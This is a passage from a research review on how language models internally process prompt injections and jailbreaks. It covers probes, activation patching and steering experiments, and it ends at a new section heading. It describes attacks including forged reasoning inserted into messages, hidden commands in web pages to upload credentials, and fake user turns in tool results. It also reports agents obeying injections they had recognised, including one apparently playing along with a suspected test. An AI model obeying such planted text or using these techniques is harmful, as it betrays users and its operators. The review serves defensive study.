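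### Reading the attack from the inside

An early detector used attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing the current one. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens so far. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that weight went from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction. In some heads it dropped sharply when the data contained an injected instruction, which the paper calls the distraction effect. The total across heads was lowest for the kinds of attack that succeeded most often. The detector averages the weight over the affected heads and raises an alarm when the average is too low. Hung and colleagues chose these heads using 30 generated sentences with a simple attack added to each, and reported that the same heads worked on other datasets.

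Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran the detector on AgentDojo's banking and Slack agent tasks and got near-chance results with most model families. They attribute this to the long, structured outputs that tools return, which break the method's assumptions about where attention goes. Their AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, but a classifier they trained on all the heads also transferred poorly to AgentDojo. The distraction effect may therefore describe short prompts better than agents. It was also only a correlation, so it did not show that the shift in attention makes a model obey.

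*Get my drift?* (2024) compares a model's activations after it has read only the user's task with its activations after it has also read outside text. A classifier trained on the difference can detect whether the outside text has added another task.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found similar signals in agents and in very large models. They labelled each of an agent's turns by whether the latest tool result contained an injected command, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They then trained simple probes on the activations just before the response began. Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 AUROC on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were all absent from training. The researchers used the test data to pick each model's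 best layer, so these scores are slightly inflated.

The signal does not stop the model from obeying. On Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.999 on attacks that another language model had rewritten until they worked. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. In the reasoning traces they examined, the agent either never mentioned the risk of injection or mentioned it without changing what it did next.

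To close the gap, they inserted a short passage of reasoning about injections whenever the probe raised an alarm. This cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage at every turn, with no probe, cut it to 3.6%. The protection therefore comes from the passage, and the probe mainly keeps the passage from disrupting ordinary tasks. The agent completed 69.1% of those tasks with the probe and 54.3% when the passage was inserted at every turn. The experiment shows that the model can resist injections if something makes it consider them, but not that the signal the probe reads plays any part in resisting.

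The probes also don't all seem to detect the same thing. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 candidate explanations, asked each model to judge them on thousands of examples, and checked which judgements best tracked the probe's output. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the explanation that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For the three models that attackers hijacked least often, it was the risk that injected instructions were influencing the planned response. A signal tied to the model's next step might be more useful for resisting attacks, but three models are too few to establish that.

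### Overwriting an obedient state

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to test for causes in five models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. They did most of the work on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. A system prompt made the model a customer-service assistant for a fictional company, AcmeCorp, and told it to politely decline anything unrelated to the company's products. They sent it 300 test queries, including blunt attempts to override the rules, attempts disguised as stories or role-play, and ordinary questions.

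The researchers averaged the model's activations at the last prompt token over the runs in which it resisted an attack, separately for each layer. They then reran an attack that the model had obeyed, replacing the activation at one layer with the resistant average for that layer. They let the model finish its response and recorded whether it now resisted. The flip rate is the share of obedient runs that an edit turns into resistant ones. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where an edit can change the outcome.

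A probe could tell attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Overwriting had little effect up to layer 18, but the flip rate then climbed steeply, reaching 91.7% at layer 24. In the other models, overwriting worked best at a layer between 63% and 91% of the way through the network. Peak flip rates ranged from 77% to 92% across the study's main tests.

The signal in the first layer seems to reflect whether the words look like an attack, which is much less than representing that a command lacks authority. When Wen and colleagues compared attacks with harmless queries full of attack-like vocabulary, a detector at layer 1 scored 0.888 AUROC and one at layer 24 scored 0.993. When they respelled the attacks with digits in place of letters, the layer 1 detector caught 13.3% of them and the layer 24 detector caught them all.

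The late peak also needs cautious interpretation, because edits to late layers can change almost any behaviour. The best control uses prompts on which the model sometimes obeyed the hidden command and sometimes resisted it across several sampled responses. The unedited model resisted in 57% of responses to these prompts. Inserting the average from resistant runs at layer 24 raised this to 93%, inserting the average from obedient runs left it at 54%, and a random edit of matched size lowered it to 15%. The effect therefore depends on what the resistant average contains, and differences between easy and hard prompts can't explain it.

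Most of the information that determines whether the model complies reaches layer 24 from earlier layers, rather than being computed there. Each layer has an attention part and a second part, called an MLP, that processes each token separately. Overwriting the output of either part alone at layer 24 flipped only 21.4% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the whole activation. Wen and colleagues therefore call layer 24 a point of leverage, a more modest claim than the one in their title.

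The researchers also tested how much of the activation, a vector of 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, they needed to edit. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the directions along which the obedient and resistant states vary most, then restricted the edit to the top few. One direction gave a flip rate of 33.3%, four gave 63.1% and eight gave 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for the full edit. Eight directions also recovered about 90% of the full effect in the 14-billion and 32-billion-weight models. A few directions thus produce most of the resistance, but a single direction, which is often enough to switch off refusal, does not.

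### Varied wording, retrieved text and agents

These flip rates come from attacks that the researchers wrote themselves for one fictional company. They fell sharply on more varied material. Wen and colleagues repeated the test on public collections of attacks, using a resistant average computed from each collection, and on commands planted in retrieved text:

| Attacks that Qwen3-4B obeyed | Layer edited | Flipped by the resistant average | Flipped by a random edit |
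|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from BIPIA, an injection benchmark | 24 | 16 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| Gandalf attacks, written by members of the public | 24 | 29 of 44 | 14 of 44 |
| Two collections with more varied phrasing | 24 | 11 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Commands inside retrieved text | 36 | 65 of 150 | 65 of 150 |

On the two varied collections, the edit worked about 12% of the time. Wen and colleagues stress that it still worked in the same part of the model, since editing early layers again had almost no effect. But the evidence for layer 24 in particular is only that editing it produced 11 flips, compared with 9 at each of several later layers. Even the BIPIA result doesn't concern indirect injection. BIPIA plants commands in emails and web pages, but the researchers moved them into the user's message.

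The last row most resembles the invoice email, and there the edit did no better than noise. Wen and colleagues think this is because the retrieved texts covered 300 topics, so their average may reflect topics more than resistance. To test this, they took an average from the blunt, direct attacks and inserted it into 44 obeyed commands from a smaller pilot set of retrieved texts. It flipped 95.5% of them at layer 24, while the pilot set's own average flipped 15.9%. They conclude that direct and indirect injections pass through the same late stage.

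That conclusion is open to doubt. The 95.5% and the failed result come from different sets of texts, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The direct-attack average also describes a model that is about to decline politely. Inserting it may make the model produce its stock refusal no matter what it was about to do, and the edited model did respond with coherent refusals. The result would be stronger evidence if the model still answered ordinary questions about AcmeCorp's products after the same edit. In both sets, the retrieved text was inside the user's message, so it had no tool label.

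The effect disappeared in agents. Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of poisoned tool results. The model carried out the attacker's action in 10 of 24 AgentDojo cases and 36 of 62 InjecAgent cases. The attacks could be detected perfectly from the first layer, but overwriting a single token's activation was never more effective than a random edit. The edit was also less effective when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, and its flip rate peaked at 21%. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, the flip rate peaked at 6%, against 4% for a random edit. The researchers suspect that in agents and reasoning models the outcome develops over many generated tokens, so no single token controls it.

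### Separating role from format

Yu and colleagues started from a different property, which they call a command's source role: whether the model should carry the command out or treat it as data. To keep role apart from punctuation, they used a design with four cells:

| | Plain | Quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76. | Execute this request: "Calculate 24 plus 76." |
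| Data | Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76. | Summarize this note: "Calculate 24 plus 76." |

With 60 commands and six families of paraphrase, this design gives 1,440 prompts. The probe scored 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B under this design, the figure given in the opening section, and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B.

All four cells are user messages, so the role label never changes. The design therefore tests whether the model registers what the user wants done with a command, which is close to the judgement needed for the invoice email. But it can't separate that judgement from the task that follows, because the model is about to calculate in the top row and summarise in the bottom row. A direction that separates the rows just before the response may capture the coming action as well as the command's authority.

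That matters for the most striking result, which comes from patching along this direction. In the weather and calculator test from the opening section, the researchers copied only the component along the role direction from the weather run into the calculator run. If *h* is the activation in the calculator run, *h*ᴰ the one in the weather run and *d* the role direction scaled to length one, the edited activation is

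*h*′ = *h* + (*d* · (*h*ᴰ − *h*)) *d*

Suppose again that activations have three numbers, with *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), *h* = (1, 2, 5) and *h*ᴰ = (6, 7, 1). The component along *d* is 2.2 for *h* and 9.2 for *h*ᴰ. The edit adds the difference, 7, to *h* along *d*, which gives (5.2, 7.6, 5). The third number keeps its value from the calculator run because *d* is zero there. The opposite edit copies everything from *h*ᴰ except the component along *d*, which gives (1.8, 1.4, 1).

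On 100 such pairs, Yu and colleagues found:

| Layer | Whole activation copied | Only the component along the role direction | Everything except that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model switched from the calculator to the weather tool. These prompts contain no injection, and both are ordinary user requests with equal authority. A direction that measured only authority would have about the same value in both, and copying it would change nothing. By layer 18, the direction must therefore also carry information about which tool to use, so the table does not show that role controls action from that layer onwards. Yu and colleagues say that the test measures the model's sensitivity to edits along this direction, not the effect of changing role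 alone.

### From tool choice to real attacks

AgentDojo's Slack attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time after editing along the role direction and 34.2% after editing along a random one, so the role direction was hardly better. Yu and colleagues got better results with a direction computed from runs in which the model was hijacked and runs in which it resisted (see the opening section).

They also swapped whole activations between pairs of Slack runs that had the same task and tool-output frame, where the attack succeeded in one run and failed in the other. At layer 20, inserting the activation from the hijacked run made 65.4% of the previously resisted attacks succeed, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. The reverse swap lowered the attack success rate in the hijacked runs to 15.2%.

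A difference in methods could explain why this result appears to contradict that of Wen and colleagues, whose single-token edits had no effect in agents. Yu and colleagues copied from one closely matched run, while Wen and colleagues inserted an average over many runs. Wen and colleagues' own work on retrieved text suggests that such averages lose the useful part. However, copying from a matched run can carry over the particular tool call that the hijacked model was about to write, so its success is weak evidence about why the model was going to write that call. The two teams also used different models.

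Varying where the edit is made gives better evidence about the cause. On a separate set of 96 runs with a baseline attack success rate of 84.4%, Yu and colleagues edited along a direction derived from attack outcomes. Editing the last token before the action lowered the rate to 31.3%, and editing the tokens of the injected passage lowered it to 28.1%. Editing a random token left it at 83.3%. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Because the injected passage comes before the response, editing it can't work merely by overwriting the next word, so the way the model represents the passage seems to affect whether it obeys.

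An edit at one token can lose its effect during a long task. In runs that had reached at least a third step, the attack success rate was 38.6% with an edit at layer 20 but 84.1% with the same edit at layer 24. Editing the entire tool output at layer 24 largely removed the problem across the full set. The single-token edit probably loses its effect because the planted command stays in the model's input, so later steps can draw on it again through unedited tokens. Attackers can also work around a fixed direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit did not reduce the success rate of attacks designed to adapt to the defence, which was 26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after.

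The poor transfer between text sources described in the opening section also appears between two parts of AgentDojo. Using a direction from Slack attacks left the success rate of office-workspace attacks at 30.5%, against a baseline of 31.2%, while a direction from workspace attacks lowered it to about 20%. Role was still readable across sources, since the role probe's score fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 after the researchers removed everything their classifier used to tell the sources apart. Models evidently have a signal for "this is data" that is shared across sources, but nobody has found a single edit that makes them act on it across those sources.

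Conflicts between system and user instructions show a similar gap between predicting a model's behaviour and controlling it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicts over matters such as format and style. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and its activations predicted which instruction it would follow. The directions that best separated the outcomes gave little control over them. An average of directions fitted to individual conflicts worked better, raising obedience to the system instruction from 13.2% to 53.0%, though only on four conflicts in one model. The edit in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) changed how the model followed instructions, but didn't reliably make it favour the system instruction and somewhat resembled a random disturbance.

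### Resisting without refusing

Refusal shows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can recognize harm and still comply. In both cases, recognition also seems to be separate from the training that teaches a model how to respond. Wen and colleagues could identify attacks perfectly at layer 1 of Qwen3-4B both before and after instruction training, though that training cut the share of attacks the model obeyed from 65% to 28%. But refusing harmful requests and resisting hidden commands could both involve recognition followed by action without sharing any components.

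Wen and colleagues' results seem to suggest shared mechanisms, because the resistance they studied is itself refusal. Their system prompt tells the model to decline off-topic requests, and they classify a run as resistant if the model does so. They tracked the outcome through the layers by comparing the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry" as the next word, and Son and colleagues' shared refusal direction affects much the same words. The eight-dimensional subspace therefore probably overlaps at least slightly with the refusal direction.

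An overlap of that kind would tell us little about the invoice email. In the main AcmeCorp tests, the attack comes from the user, who has some authority, and the operator has asked the model to decline. By contrast, Yu and colleagues count a run as resisted if the agent ignores the planted command and completes the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks against 19 models working as agents, reports that explicit refusal is rare and that safety classifiers built for chat work poorly on commands planted in an agent's surroundings.

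The closest thing to direct evidence of an overlap is *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use*, a blog post by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group. The researchers gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B a web page containing a recipe and a planted command to deposit money in an account. When the tool result had only one field, the model called the deposit tool immediately. When they added a separate title field, the model did not call the tool, and a feature that promotes "I" as the next word became strongly active. Turning that feature down made the model call the deposit tool again. Zenity Labs describes this "Say I" feature as common in refusals and had also found it in an earlier post on jailbreaks and injections.

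So a component that takes part in refusals can also block an injected tool call, at least in one model on a handful of prompts. But the word "I" also begins many other responses, such as an offer to help or a question about what the user wants, so the feature may only make the model more likely to write a sentence instead of a tool call. Other details in the post suggest there is less overlap. Features related to cybersecurity, which appeared in the group's earlier post, were absent from these injections, perhaps because a bank deposit doesn't look like an attack. In another example, the model seemed to obey mainly because it was repeating the pattern of an earlier, legitimate tool call, which would be a cause of security failures that involves neither harm nor authority.

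### The experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have removed the refusal direction from a model and measured whether injections succeed more often. None appears to have reported the angle between the refusal direction and a direction that controls obedience to injected commands, either. Some studies come close. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) removed the refusal direction from an agent, but it studied misuse, where the harmful task comes from the user. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a direction that governs whether a model calls a tool at all, and cites the refusal direction as the closest precedent.

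The angle would be easier to measure, and Wen and colleagues' setting would be a convenient place to start. One would compute the refusal direction for Qwen3-4B in the usual way, from harmful and harmless requests, and measure how much of it lies within their eight-dimensional subspace. A random direction in 2,560 dimensions would have on average 8/2,560, or about 0.3%, of its squared length there. This baseline is too easy to beat, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A fairer comparison would use directions for unrelated behaviours, such as answering in French. The same measurement on Yu and colleagues' Slack direction would be more informative, since their resisted runs need not contain refusals.

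Geometry alone can't show whether content-safety and security failures share mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed. The main test has to be an ablation that removes the refusal direction at every layer and token, as Arditi and colleagues did, so that the researcher doesn't have to guess at which position an edit will work. The researcher should compute the direction from prompts that include tools, because *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that the refusal signal is weaker in four of five models when tools are present.

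The test prompts should cover the four cases in the opening section's table (the invoice and harassment commands, each from the bookkeeper and from an email), matched as closely as Son and colleagues' sets of four. The emailed invoice command is the crucial one, because its content is harmless. Several results are possible:

| After the refusal direction is gone, the assistant | Most likely explanation |
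|---|---|
| obeys both emailed commands more often | The direction helps the model resist injections in general |
| obeys only the emailed harassment command more often | The direction responds to harmful content, whatever its source |
| obeys more often only where it used to decline in words | The two failures have a late stage in common that produces refusals |
| obeys neither emailed command more often | Resistance relies on something else, or on another refusal direction |

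The experiment needs two controls. The first is to check that the edited assistant can still forward invoices when the bookkeeper asks, and that it has not become more likely to call tools in general. If it has, a rise in obeyed injections might reflect a shift along the tool-calling direction. The second is to edit the model along a random direction by the same amount, which would show how much damage any edit of that size does.

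To show a double dissociation, researchers would also have to do the reverse ablation, removing the direction that separates hijacked from resisted runs and checking whether the model still refuses the nerve-agent question. They would have to test Slack messages, other tool outputs and stored memory separately, because the effective directions differ between them. This doesn't require a large laboratory, since Yu and colleagues report about 80 GPU-hours for their main experiments, and the models, the attacks and both kinds of direction are already available.

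## Does mistaking who is speaking explain both failures?

Ye and colleagues make the strongest case so far that jailbreaks and prompt injections share a mechanism. They argue that a language model judges who wrote a piece of text mainly by how it sounds, even when the text's role label indicates someone else. They call this error role confusion. On this account, the bookkeeper's assistant forwards the invoices because the instruction in the email sounds like something the bookkeeper would write. Similarly, a chat model can give dangerous directions when part of the user's message sounds like the model's own reasoning, because the model acts on it as a decision it has already made.

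The evidence that role confusion causes failures is stronger for injections than for jailbreaks, and the jailbreak evidence covers only attacks in which text imitates another role.

### Reading a role from the activations

To measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, Ye and colleagues used the probes described in the opening section, trained on identical web text under each of the five role labels. They used 250 passages, and the probe had to identify the label from the activations at each token, leaving out the markers themselves. For an activation vector *h*, the probe gives each role *r* the probability

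P(*r*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

Training sets a vector *w* and a number *b* for each role, and the sum is over all roles. A token's user score and reasoning score are its probabilities for the user and reasoning roles. The paper calls these scores Userness and CoTness, after "chain of thought".

Such a probe can learn only how the label changes the activations. If a token with no label then gets a high reasoning score, something else about the text must be changing the activations in the same way a reasoning label does.

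Ye and colleagues found this effect in a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation under a user label. They then relabelled real users' messages as tool output in four models. The messages still had average user scores of 76 to 88%, and their tool scores never exceeded 20%.

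They go too far in concluding that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Nobody could have trained the probes if labels left no trace there. When label and style conflict, style has the larger effect in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, but the label still has some. In gpt-oss-20b, changing the label on users' messages from user to tool lowered their average user score from 99.7% to 87.6%, or from odds of roughly 330 to 1 to 7 to 1. In Qwen3-30B, the odds only fell from about 5 to 1 to 3 to 1.

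Position can also outweigh the label. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input gets a high system score even if it has no label. A correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens into the input scored only about 5%.

### Imitating the model's own reasoning

Many recent models write private reasoning before they answer, then act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by adding fake reasoning to the user's message. They had a second model write passages that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. Each attack was a single message, and the attacker had no access to the target's weights.

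Six OpenAI models received 313 harmful requests with and without the imitation reasoning. Without it, the models complied with 0 to 4% of the requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and three GPT-5 models complied with between 17 and 52%. The average across the six models was about 60%.

Imitation reasoning also worked on agents. The researchers asked agents to summarise 100 web pages, each containing a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. The command alone succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding imitation reasoning to the page raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%. So a single technique produced both content-safety failures and security failures.

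The technique doesn't seem to work by persuasion. Imitation reasoning with an absurd justification, such as the user's clothing, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. But when a model rewrote the imitation reasoning in ordinary prose while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure produced about two-thirds of that drop, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered success by 19 percentage points. Rewrites that lowered the reasoning score more also tended to lower the success rate more.

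These models date from 2025. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. The researchers think the closed models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including their own reasoning, but still don't identify roles correctly.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

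If role confusion causes these failures, attacks that produce more of it should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this in chat with 626 attempts, pairing each of 313 requests with a stylised and a plain version of the forgery. The success rate was 9% where the forged text had the lowest reasoning scores and 90% where it had the highest.

For agents, they kept the hidden command fixed and varied the text around it. Some of the 212 framings they wrote stated explicitly that the command came from the user or from a tool, and others imitated role markers. They measured the user score only on the words of the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

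The user score predicted success even after controlling for the role the framing declared (regression coefficient 6.01). On that estimate, raising the user score by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601).

All of these predictions come from gpt-oss-20b, which may be unusually well suited to the method. Ye and colleagues note in their write-up that a linear probe separates roles especially easily in this model, and that many other models don't separate the reasoning role as clearly.

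Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tried an adapted version of the probes on two other models, using the system score of the planted text. They measured how well the score distinguished attacks from harmless inputs, with successful and failed attacks considered separately. They did the same for the attention measure from Hung and colleagues, which tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the original instruction:

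| Measure | Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System score | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| System score | Gemma-4-26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention | Gemma-4-26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The system score was higher for attacks that worked, as role confusion predicts, but the attention measure better separated successful attacks from failed ones. The Gemma result is also weaker than it looks. Of its 569 successful attacks, 234 had failed until the researchers added text that presented the command as authoritative. That addition alone could raise the system score. The researchers also put the outside text in the user's message, so the text had no tool label to override.

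### Impersonating the user is not enough

If the assistant treats an email as if the bookkeeper had written it, the command moves from the email column to the user column in the opening section's table. The assistant would then forward the invoices, but it should still refuse to send the harassing messages, because it should refuse even if the bookkeeper asked.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by impersonating the user. They planted fake user turns, which asked for malicious tasks, in the tool results of AgentDojo's office tasks. For comparison, they had the real user ask openly for the same malicious tasks.

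| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when planted text imitated the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The imitation worked almost as well as being the user for four of the six models, and it didn't work much better for any of them. Claude Opus 5 left about 70% of the tasks undone in both conditions. One would expect this if a model can still judge content after it has misjudged authority. The totals don't prove it, since they don't show whether the model declined the same tasks in both conditions, and some tasks may have failed for other reasons. Edelman and colleagues also let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, whereas some real tools would filter them.

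Confusing a stranger with the user can therefore cause a security failure, but it doesn't explain why a model would do something it refuses to do for its user. For that to happen, the model has to mistake the planted text for something it trusts more than the user on questions of harm, such as its own conclusion that the request is allowed. Ye and colleagues' agent attacks involved both kinds of confusion. The hidden commands averaged a user score of 51%, and the forged reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 84%.

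Ye and colleagues varied style and measured the reasoning score in the chat predictions, but varied framing and measured the user score in the agent predictions. This difference weakens the case for a shared mechanism. Both scores come from one classifier, but the model could still represent "this is my reasoning" and "this is the user" separately, so an edit that fixed one confusion might not fix the other. Forged reasoning is the better candidate for a shared cause because it worked in both settings.

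### Is the confusion a cause?

The scores could predict compliance without role confusion causing it, since style might separately raise the reasoning score and make the model comply. To test this, Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the chat experiment on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions. The main results came out in the same direction. Mogford then moved the activations for the plainly worded forgeries along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. This raised their reasoning score to about 93%, but they still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the stylised forgeries.

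One of Mogford's controls weakens this apparently strong evidence against role confusion. Edits using a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attacks should have changed the outcome, but they also had little effect, so the editing method may have been too weak. Replacing the forged passage's activations with those of the plain version lowered attack success from 75% to 25%, but a random edit of the same size lowered it just as much.

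Mogford's more telling result, which doesn't depend on any edits, is that the reasoning score stops predicting which attacks succeed when style is held fixed. The rise from 9% to 90% may therefore mostly reflect the difference between stylised and plain forgeries, which differ in many ways besides apparent role. Mogford also found that about 95% of the difference in activations between the two versions lay outside the probe's role directions. That is weaker evidence, because rewriting a passage changes its words and syntax, and much of that change would be unrelated to role on either theory.

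In a reply to Mogford, Charles Ye agreed that the probe directions measure role confusion but don't control it, and that other explanations are harder to rule out in the chat experiment. Ye rests the causal claim mainly on the agent experiment, using a method that economists use when they can't manipulate a cause directly. The method relies on an instrument, which changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Here the instrument is the framing, which changes who seems to have written the command but not the command itself. Ye argues that anything else that could explain the correlation would have to respond to both real labels and declared roles and also influence compliance, so it would be role identity or a part of it.

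This argument works only if the framing affects compliance solely by changing the perceived speaker. But an imitation role marker also suggests that the web page has ended and something new has begun, which could increase compliance by making the command more prominent, whoever seems to have written it. Controlling for the declared role doesn't rule this out.

A steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b in mid-2026 provides more direct evidence. The experimenters placed a hidden command after either a user declaration or a tool declaration, and computed the average difference in activations over the command's words between the two cases. Adding that difference to the activations of commands declared as tool text raised their user scores, and the attack success rate rose from nearly 0% to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from those of commands declared as user text reduced the success rate to nearly 0%.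 The text stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour. But the difference could reflect more than role, because it captures everything that varies between the two declarations. The experimenters also didn't try to steer the reasoning score, so the chat half of the theory still lacks a successful causal test.

The result may not generalise to other models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found that the role signal causally affected whether gpt-oss-20b obeyed injections, but found no such link in Qwen3-30B. Ye and colleagues had found that style outweighs labels in Qwen3-30B too. Evidently, a model can show role confusion on a probe without the role signal controlling what it does.

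A probe's direction also depends partly on how researchers fit it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* used three standard methods to find a direction that predicts whether Llama-3.1-8B will follow the system or the user. The three directions all predicted this well but differed widely, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30. One failed attempt to steer with a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the property the probe measures has no effect.

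### Obeying a command after recognising it

Some agents obey injections even after identifying them as injections, which is part of the knowledge–action gap that Dong and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. According to figures cited by Gupta and Tembey, in 47% of 634 turns with a detected injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but did nothing to protect against it.

Fisher, an independent researcher who ran about 5,000 informal injection trials on 42 models, found something similar in a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights. The model identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials and complied in 39 of those. Its reasoning suggests that it may have complied because it recognised the trial as a test and guessed that the tester wanted it to. The planted command asked for an obviously artificial phrase, so this may be weak evidence about real attacks.

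These cases make it less likely that a mistake about the source is the whole explanation. They don't refute role confusion, because a model might identify an injection in its reasoning while its activations still represent the command as user text, and nobody measured role scores in either set of trials.

Another of Fisher's results suggests the same thing. A calmly worded command in a tool result succeeded in 85 of 96 trials when it was to add a phrase to the model's answer, but in only 33 of 96 when it was to replace the answer with the phrase. Neither version imitated a role marker, so they probably looked about equally like user text. Success seems to have depended heavily on how much the command interfered with the user's task.

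### Can a model both know and mistake a command's role?

Yu and colleagues found that models' activations distinguish commands to carry out from commands to treat as data, even when formatting gives no clue. This seems to conflict with role confusion, because it is odd that models would mistake an email for the user if they represent that difference so clearly.

But the two kinds of probe measure different properties. Ye and colleagues' probes detect which label seems to surround a piece of text. Yu and colleagues' main probe detects whether the user wants a command carried out. Only the user's words can indicate this to the model, because the label never varies.

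Those words are the same kind of cue as the declarations in Ye and colleagues' agent experiment, where a command's user score rose when text on a web page said the command came from the user. Both findings make sense if models judge a command's status largely from the words around it. Models would then judge correctly when the user supplies those words, but an attacker who supplied them could mislead the model.

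Researchers could check this by running both probes on the same attacks. They would give an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising an email, and vary only whether the email claims that its command comes from the user. If the user score rises and Yu and colleagues' probe also switches from classifying the command as data to classifying it as an instruction, the confusion has reached the model's representation of what the user wants. If that probe still classifies the command as data when the agent obeys it, the model has kept the distinction but failed to act on it.

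The evidence on labels is harder to reconcile with the strongest version of role confusion. *How Language Models Choose Sides* compared conflicts between a system message and a user message with conflicts inside a single user message. Labelling the first instruction as a system message raised compliance with it by 20 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and 45 in Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it by 26 and 29 points in two Llama models. Labels can therefore affect behaviour, even in the model that provides most of the evidence for role confusion, at least when neither instruction imitates another role.

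Edelman and colleagues explain how a model could come to rely on both role markers and wording. Outside text can't produce the real markers, so a model could identify every role correctly from those markers alone. But wording and markers nearly always agree in training data, so a model can do equally well there by learning roles from wording, from anything that resembles a marker, or from the real markers. When the researchers asked models who had sent a particular message, misleading wording and imitation markers both often led to wrong answers, though how often varied by model.

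Fisher's trials with Claude Opus 5 suggest that a recent model can resist a plain command in a tool result but still be vulnerable to one surrounded by imitation markers. The model obeyed none of six plain commands in tool results, but all six when the same text arrived as a real user message. It obeyed about five times in six when one type of imitation marker surrounded the command in the tool result, and never when the same wording appeared without markers. Six trials per condition are too few to estimate rates, but this pattern doesn't fit a model that ignores where text comes from.

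### Jailbreaks that impersonate nobody

Ye and colleagues say in a footnote that their theory covers only jailbreaks that impersonate a more trusted role. The bookkeeper doesn't impersonate anyone in the nerve-agent question or the harassment request, so a model that perceived every role correctly could still comply with either.

It probably wouldn't prevent many jailbreaks either. Chua and colleagues' rewording and code attacks suppressed the model's harm signal before the reply, and neither obviously involves a false source. The persona attack might, because instructions that give the model a new character could resemble a system message. Ye and colleagues leave open whether role confusion explains other families of attack, and measuring role scores for these three attacks would be a simple way to start testing that.

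It is also unclear how forged reasoning affects the steps that lead to refusal, since no published study appears to have measured a model's harm and refusal signals during such an attack. If the model treats the forgery as a decision it has already made, the harm signal should stay high while the refusal signal falls, as in Chua and colleagues' persona attack. If the harm signal falls too, the forgery may be changing the model's assessment of the request. Taking the same measurements in an agent that reads forged reasoning in an email would show whether the forgery disrupts the same step in both failures.

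## Does a model that refuses in words also refuse in actions?

The bookkeeper's request to send a former colleague harassing messages differs from the nerve-agent question mainly in that the model would comply by sending emails instead of writing an answer. In most models tested, this difference strongly affects whether they refuse, which it shouldn't if a single mechanism governed refusal for every kind of output.

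### The same request with and without tools

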